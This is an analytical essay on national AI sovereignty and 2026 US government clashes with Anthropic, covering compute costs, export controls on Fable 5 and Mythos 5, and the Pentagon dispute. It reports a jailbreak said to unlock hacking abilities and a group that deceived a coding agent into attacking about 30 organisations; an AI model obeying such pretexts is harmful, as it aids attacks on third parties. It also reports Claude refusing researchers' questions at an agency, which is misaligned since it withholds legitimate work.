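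| Capability | What the country gains | Cost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | A frontier model that no other state can withhold | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | The United States and China, and possibly a rich bloc |
| Running a model at home | Service that continues after a foreign supplier stops | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Most middle-income countries; smaller ones jointly |
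| Adapting an open-weight model | Better performance in local languages and fields | Under $10 million per model | Almost any country |
| Testing models and training staff | The ability to judge and operate what it obtains | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Most middle-income countries |
| Governing use and holding data | Power to audit systems and protect sensitive records | Modest, mostly for lawyers and regulators | Any country with working institutions |

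People often confuse these capabilities. A country could keep every hospital record at home and still lose access to the foreign model that analyzes them. It could also run a downloaded model on its own chips without knowing how to train a better one.

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, spending $100 million on running models would take 0.1% of one year's output. Building a one-gigawatt data centre like those of the leading developers would take nearly 40%, because each costs nearly $40 billion.

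In a 100,000-chip cluster, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the rest of the cluster. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3, so the smallest recommended set would cost about $2 million to $3 million. With $100 million, a country could buy 30 to 50 of these sets. That might cover a government's most sensitive work, but it would not replace the foreign AI services that a whole economy uses.

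A country can always build last year's model for less than it originally cost. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If the leading model costs $1 billion to train today, matching it in two years would cost about $125 million. But if spending at the frontier keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, the leading model in two years would cost $4 billion to $12 billion. The country would have the model it wanted two years earlier but would still be far behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that spending growth may be slowing as power and capital run short, which would help countries that are behind.

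#### National programmes so far

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight Falcon models and an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion on similar terms. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would together have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000.

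Britain, which has strong researchers but no frontier developer of its own, has committed £2 billion to increase its public compute twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A British consortium is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can buy the lower four capabilities in the table but not a guarantee that American models will stay available.

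Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty. If AI becomes able to improve itself quickly and still needs enormous amounts of energy and capital, he thinks they will never catch up. This is a good argument against trying to match the United States in training models, but a weaker one against running a model domestically, which is worth doing even if the model is a year old.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

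European politicians treated the cut-off as proof that Europe depended too much on the United States. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe couldn't remain a market for technology that others design, finance and control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should speed up work on its own models. President Macron warned that governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

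There was less agreement on what to do. In France, the conservative Bruno Retailleau wanted to steer public purchasing towards sovereign suppliers, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon's left-wing party wanted to put national savings into digital infrastructure and open talks at the UN, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. France's advisory council on AI called for Europe to control its own infrastructure and keep its talent, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). The European Commission's spokesman said, more mildly, that Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

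Researchers also disagreed. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich told the Science Media Center that AI needed an "Airbus moment", with European countries investing together in models and chips as they once did in aircraft. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 however much it spent. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

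#### Money and contracts

Mistral gained the most visible new business, a deal with Microsoft worth several billion dollars, which it announced on 21 July. Microsoft will rent some of Mistral's European chips, and Microsoft's customers will be able to run Mistral's models in its cloud or on their own machines. Some of those machines can work without an internet connection, according to IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised "continuous and assured access".

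In September Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round that included money from the European Union and Samsung, as mitk.am's *Ինչպես է Էմանուել Մակրոնը Ֆրանսիայի սիրելի արհեստական ինտելեկտին բերել համաշխարհային ասպարեզ* (2026) reports. Investors valued the company at more than €21 billion, up from about €12 billion in late 2025.

It is hard to tell how much of this the cut-off caused, because Mistral had already committed €1.2 billion to data centres in Sweden in February and borrowed $830 million for one near Paris in the spring. Mistral also remains small compared with Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in May 2026, roughly 19 times Mistral's September round. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets a target of up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which would cost more than ten times what the company raised in September.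 *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral as more appealing after June but still using American technology to try to catch up with the leading AI developers.

Most large companies hedged instead of switching to European suppliers. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside several American and European models, and Renault uses Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The German software company SAP argued in June that fully local infrastructure might be "neither feasible nor desirable". The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would apply only to purchases by public bodies, and nearly all foreign cloud companies could still compete for them. The companies' choices are not necessarily complacent, since a hospital might reasonably pay more than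 a car manufacturer for a guaranteed service.

#### Whether the United States meant to target Europe

The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order was a security measure and not an attempt to hurt Europe. According to the press reports he relies on, officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from everyone, including Americans. When they turned to an order, the strongest tool immediately available was export controls, which distinguish foreigners from Americans. Anthropic then disabled the models for everybody, and the government seemed content with that, which would be odd if its aim had been to hurt Europe.

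The facts behind the order are still uncertain. The government did not publish its letter, and Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that at least one security researcher viewed what officials considered a bypass as defensive research. Another account, from a single source, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Christakis better explains how the cut-off began, but his argument fits its last days less well. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but otherwise only approved American institutions could use it. So for a few days, a customer's nationality affected access. This shows that the United States can restore access selectively, though not that it planned to coerce Europe.

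He also accepts that Europe's dependence is real and the United States acted without consulting its allies. The motive matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If officials hastily chose a clumsy measure, an agreement with allies on notice and exemptions could prevent a repeat. If a future president withheld AI to win a trade dispute, that president would probably break such an agreement too, and only a working alternative would help.

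### Preparing for a short or a long cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without frontier developers combine several measures. These countries would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models at home, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool capacity with neighbours, train and retain specialists, and fix basic weaknesses in their computer security. Woodward and Rogoyski don't test the plan against outages of particular lengths, although the June cut-off lasted about 18 days and a serious diplomatic dispute could last two years.

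| Measure | In an 18-day cut-off | In a two-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Could prevent it or give time to prepare | Weak unless the country can retaliate |
| Running models at home | Keeps essential services going | Still works, but needs replacement chips |
| Open-weight reserve | Works if the country has already installed and tested it | Ages, unless developers release better models |
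| Pooled regional capacity | Helps only if it already exists | More useful, as members have time to expand it |
| Specialists | Can move services to another model | Can adapt models and perhaps train new ones |
| Basic security | Reduces harm from attacks | Still useful, though attackers' AI improves |

The guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy for customers. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum in June, when thirty days' notice would have covered the whole episode. In a two-year dispute, the outcome would depend mainly on whether the dependent country has something the other side needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, but many small countries have nothing comparable.

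A downloaded model is useful in a short cut-off only if somebody has set it up in advance. Staff who had to order chips, install Kimi K3 and connect it to a hospital's records could easily need more than 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries store the weights themselves, own enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They also suggest using at least two suppliers from different producer countries, much as Siemens already does. A copy on a foreign company's server would not be a safe reserve, because that company might have to stop service too.

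Pooling chips lets small countries share engineers, buildings and bulk discounts. But a pool can't work like ordinary insurance, where few members claim at once, because all its members could lose access together. Suppose five countries share enough chips for two of them. If one country's data centre fails, the pool can cover that country's needs. If the United States cuts off all five, the pool covers 40% of what they need, and the members have to decide whose hospitals get computing power first.

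Countries with little compute struggle to keep specialists, because the best of them want to work where the chips are. Keeping them may be getting easier. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The value of a national reserve depends on how likely a long cut-off is. Suppose losing foreign AI costs a country $10 million a day, and a reserve that costs $50 million a year would prevent half the damage. In an 18-day cut-off the reserve would save $90 million, so the chance of one would have to be about 56% a year to justify the expense. In a two-year cut-off it would save $3.65 billion, so a chance of about 1.4% a year would be enough. The case for a reserve therefore rests mainly on rare, long cut-offs, even though only the 18-day one has actually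 happened.

A reserve would not give a country equal capability. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first don't need the best available model. Attackers with better AI would still gain an advantage over two years. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for countries with little money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

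### Whether denial produces rivals

Woodward and Rogoyski draw on three older cases in which the United States restricted access to a technology. In each case, those it excluded looked for alternatives, with widely varying success.

#### Satellite navigation

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Other powers spent tens of billions of dollars between them on alternatives: China developed BeiDou, Europe created Galileo, and Russia restored its GLONASS network. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own systems anyway, since their armed forces could not rely on an American one. Galileo is the strongest example because America's allies paid for it.

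The comparison fails because frontier models become outdated faster than satellite navigation does. Galileo is still useful if GPS improves, because a receiver that finds its position within a few metres is good enough for most purposes. A country that built a frontier model would have to pay more each year to stay at the frontier. Galileo also took years to build and offered its first services only in 2016, so a similar AI project that began after a country lost access to foreign models would come too late to help in a two-year dispute. However, countries can already download open-weight models as a backup, while a backup satellite system has to be built and launched.

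#### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export but not its domestic use. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, companies complained that they were losing business, and the government had largely given up the restrictions by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

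A foreign programmer who read the right papers could write encryption software as good as the American kind and run it on an ordinary computer. A programmer who reads about a frontier model still needs its weights, or billions of dollars to train another. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to what happens after a developer releases weights, but not to models that companies keep on their own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even if controls eventually fail, a country that loses access for months or years suffers in the meantime.

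#### Cold War technology

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. These limits led the bloc to develop its own computer industry, which built machines such as the Ryad series, a copy of IBM's System/360. The bloc's computers stayed years behind the originals.

CoCom's members agreed on restrictions against a common adversary, whereas in June 2026 the United States acted alone and its allies lost access too. CoCom also controlled machines and blueprints, which stay useful to whoever already has them. A government can cut off an AI service's existing customers in a day, so they have more reason to prepare in advance.

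American controls on AI chips have kept China's share of the world's compute small, but Chinese developers still produced Kimi K3. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This case is closer to the Ryad computers than to encryption. The controls gave China more reason to build a rival industry, although they also made it harder to do so.

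The United States' allies may not need to build their own rival to American models. CEPA's Lewis expects customers who distrust American suppliers to choose Chinese models over European ones, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also says they are likely to turn to China. Renting a Chinese model over a network only changes which government can cut a company off, but downloading the weights reduces the company's dependence on both governments.

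### Models that nobody can recall

If users of an open-weight model find a dangerous ability that its developer missed, the developer can't withdraw the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. Open weights are therefore much riskier for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen.

Closed models don't prevent misuse either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations in 2025 by telling it that the group was testing defences. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using its service, whereas no developer would have been monitoring an open-weight model run on the attackers' own machines.

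Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies replied to the objection in a joint statement in July 2026. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that a few closed models would be points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI argued the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since open models help sell chips and cloud services but compete with closed models.

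The companies' reply is much stronger for hacking than for biology, because defenders can fix software flaws and the delay between closed and open models gives them some time to do so. But small organisations often fix flaws slowly, and a hospital that can't install its updates gains little from a free model.

The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, wants safeguards that depend on a model's capability and use instead of limits on publication. It notes that most people will run the largest open models through specialised cloud companies, which can check who their customers are and keep records. These measures would stop many amateurs, but not a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with a few million dollars for a set of chips.

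### Duplicated cost and foreign chips

If ten countries each spend $2 billion to train similar models, they spend $20 billion on something that one of them could have built and shared for $2 billion. They also use ten times the electricity and split a small number of experts. This is the main reason to pool training, as Kutyniok suggests, or to leave it to others and spend the money on running and testing models.

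Some duplication protects against shared faults. If every country ran the same model, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in it would affect them all. Ten models built with the same methods and data would protect much less than ten built independently. Several countries could get most of this protection from two or three joint projects.

Most sovereign projects also depend on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of those it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these partners were American. It concluded that building a national data centre mostly replaces a country's dependence on American cloud services with dependence on another part of the American industry. Mistral's new data centre near Paris will use 13,800 Nvidia chips. Alliancy's *Microsoft-Mistral* points out that Mistral's offer with Microsoft remains subject to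 the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

A country that owns its chips has more time to adapt to a supply cutoff than one that rents a service. An export ban stops new deliveries, but installed chips ordinarily keep running. If 5% of them failed each year, about 90% would still work after two years. They would be out of date by then, and the country would have trouble adding capacity, but its essential services could continue. Running a model offline also makes it much harder for a foreign government to obtain the data the model processes, whatever that government's laws allow it to demand.

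### Rulers at home

A country that frees itself from foreign suppliers may give its own ruler more power. Frazier expects strong sovereignty to centralise AI, because governments will use national security to justify channelling development through institutions they approve, and because the high cost will favour large organisations with state backing. Military work will then attract the most money, and open-source projects will lose staff and funding. As more countries do this, each will see its neighbours' secrecy as a reason for its own.

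Mistral's history shows how close a national champion can get to a head of state. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Paris that he had advised President Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies. Macron asked which companies and offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway SNCF and the defence firm Thales had expressed interest by the time the deal became official, according to mitk.am. A president may legitimately promote a French company, and nothing in the account suggests that Macron asked for control over Mistral's models. But a future president could ask for favours in return, and a company that owed its customers and public funding to the state would find it hard to refuse.

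Frazier suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent endowments for fields such as health and education. The endowments' managers would be protected from political pressure, as central bankers are. He also proposes agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and must justify any restriction. The endowments would give civilian researchers some capability of their own, though with a 5% share they would still have less than the military. The agreements would require governments to give up some of the control that makes sovereignty attractive.

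A government could also spread capability within the country. If universities, courts, newspapers and hospitals each ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no official could switch them all off by calling one company. Residents would be safer still if they could keep using foreign services, since a ruler who controlled the national model would not control every alternative. A government that wanted sovereignty only to protect its people from a foreign cut-off would have little reason to object to either measure.

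## Whether companies or governments have the last word

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic clashed twice over who decides how people may use an AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in ways the company refused to allow. Then the Commerce Department wanted the company to stop foreigners from using models it had just released. Both times, officials relied mainly on laws Congress passed in 2018, before any company sold a product like Claude.

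### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the armed forces used Claude on classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. In February it rejected Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop both limits.

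If the Pentagon can use AI for "all lawful purposes", somebody has to decide what is lawful before a case reaches court. In practice that would usually be the Pentagon's own lawyers, so the decision would stay with the executive branch. The same problem arises with Forethought's robot soldiers when a court and a president disagree about an order. However, nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a private veto over military operations is hard to reconcile with democratic control of the armed forces.

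At the end of February, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

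OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Pentagon lost one supplier but could still buy advanced AI. Competition protects a government from a company's refusal just as it protects other customers. If three developers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a request, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one agreed.

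#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, which violated its right to free speech. She also found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

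On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation.

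That is a serious worry, but parts of the evidence were thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of nearly every AI developer, so this part of the reasoning could justify excluding any of them. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

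On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found reasons later. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stays in force unless the court overturns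 it.

The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe their disagreement differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That covers far more than the two uses Anthropic says it objected to. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary terms of use instead of its position in the negotiations. He also said the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", though CNBC had reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

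Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the day before Michael's interview, it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq stock exchange, which Adevărul describes as the most any company has ever raised in a listing. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have had a much harder time surviving the same exclusion.

### The June cut-off

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, inviting developers to let officials test powerful models before release. Anthropic had already shown the government Fable 5, and released it to the public on 9 June. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then told the government about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the company's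 case in tense calls with officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone within hours. It sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued because its employees in Canada had lost access.

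On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the less restricted model, therefore came back first, presumably because officials could vet its few users more easily than the general public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, allowing Anthropic to begin restoring access worldwide.

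Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If the company can tell foreigners from Americans next time, a president could cut off only foreigners. Such an order would be easier to impose and keep in place because it would not anger American customers.

#### Two accounts of the security flaw

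David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In his view, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

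The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. Amazon would lose money if Anthropic did badly, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic wrote that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Officials had given it only verbal evidence. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases.

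The accounts differ most over what the bypass could do. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown claim that it gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. If so, a demonstration on old, minor flaws could have understated the danger. But if attackers could get the same help from other public models, withdrawing Fable 5 denied them little and took a useful tool from defenders. The security experts argued this in their letter, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Publishing its evidence would have let the government answer them, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted in June that the government had not even made its reasons public.

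Others suspected that a grudge was behind the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared powerful models with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

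The government's later behaviour is some evidence that the order against Anthropic was not purely retaliation. Two weeks afterwards, it asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it lifted the order within 18 days. Officials were probably worried about the flaw, but the quarrel with the Pentagon may well have made them less patient with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

#### Whether using a model is an export

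Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

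The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. US permanent residents are exempt. If model weights were controlled technology, letting a French engineer on a work visa open them in San Francisco would ordinarily count as an export to France.

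A customer who uses a model over an API never receives the weights. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. It also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

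The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters that the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished software programs, even though skilled programmers can work backwards from one to something like its source code. If that possibility doesn't create an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either.

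Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. If an answer contains information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on how serious the flaw was. The letter also covered both models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

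The digital rights group EFF objects to restrictions on AI models on constitutional grounds. It helped establish in the 1990s encryption disputes that the First Amendment protects computer code, and it thinks restrictions on AI models raise similar problems. Legion made a related argument in its lawsuit and also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. The legal doubts did not delay taking the models offline, because Anthropic obeyed first and then negotiated instead of suing. The next company to receive such a letter will probably do the same, since ignoring an export order would be far riskier than losing some sales.

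### Review before release

The executive order was supposed to avoid such a confrontation. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

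Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* judged the signed version even more timid than the draft. That was a reasonable reading in early June, but nobody had yet seen what might happen to a company that released a model against the government's wishes.

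The tests are classified, and the White House finalised the rules in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (10 September). They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models they cover, who may read the rules, and whether they stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating companies alike.

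OpenAI had already accepted a form of government approval. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

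Critics with very different politics call this licensing. On the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) was more cautious, calling the system voluntary in form but noting the extensive government apparatus behind it.

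Whether a request is voluntary depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. Counting only days of lost sales, accepting a guaranteed 12-day delay is better than risking an 18-day cut-off only if the cut-off is more than 67% likely. But a cut-off also disrupts customers who already depend on the model. If each day of a cut-off does the company three times as much harm as a day of delay, that threshold falls to 22%. When OpenAI agreed to wait, the ban on Fable 5 was still in force with no announced end, so OpenAI had good reason to comply even if officials never threatened it.

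The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It objects mainly to a president having the power to do so in secret and without a check. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that they did anything like this, but losing early access to a much better model could matter a great deal in a close race. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law.

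### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

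The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump hadn't said what powers the Force would have. Its only definite task is to give him recommendations within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Clayton has said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Clayton said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

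The members also have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission is investigating several AI companies and can demand documents and testimony. Michael belongs to the group that shapes policy for the whole industry while his department fights one of its largest companies in court. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department's task force cannot license models either, but it may give the White House more influence over prosecutors' decisions about AI companies.

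The Trump administration has relied on companies' promises for much of its AI oversight. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

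At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January and will aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but a company that misses one breaks no law.

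Congress could turn the promises into law. Before the elections, members had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address some of these problems. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that the Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in November. He expects the new majorities to open investigations after they take office in January. They could demand the unpublished review rules and call officials to testify. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, well beyond the majorities Novak reports.

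### China's control over its developers

The Chinese government has a clearer legal claim to approve models. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that can influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with regulators. The rules exempt systems not offered to the public in China. A 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Beijing can also restrict technology exports. In 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to its export control list while Washington was pressing for a sale of the video app TikTok.

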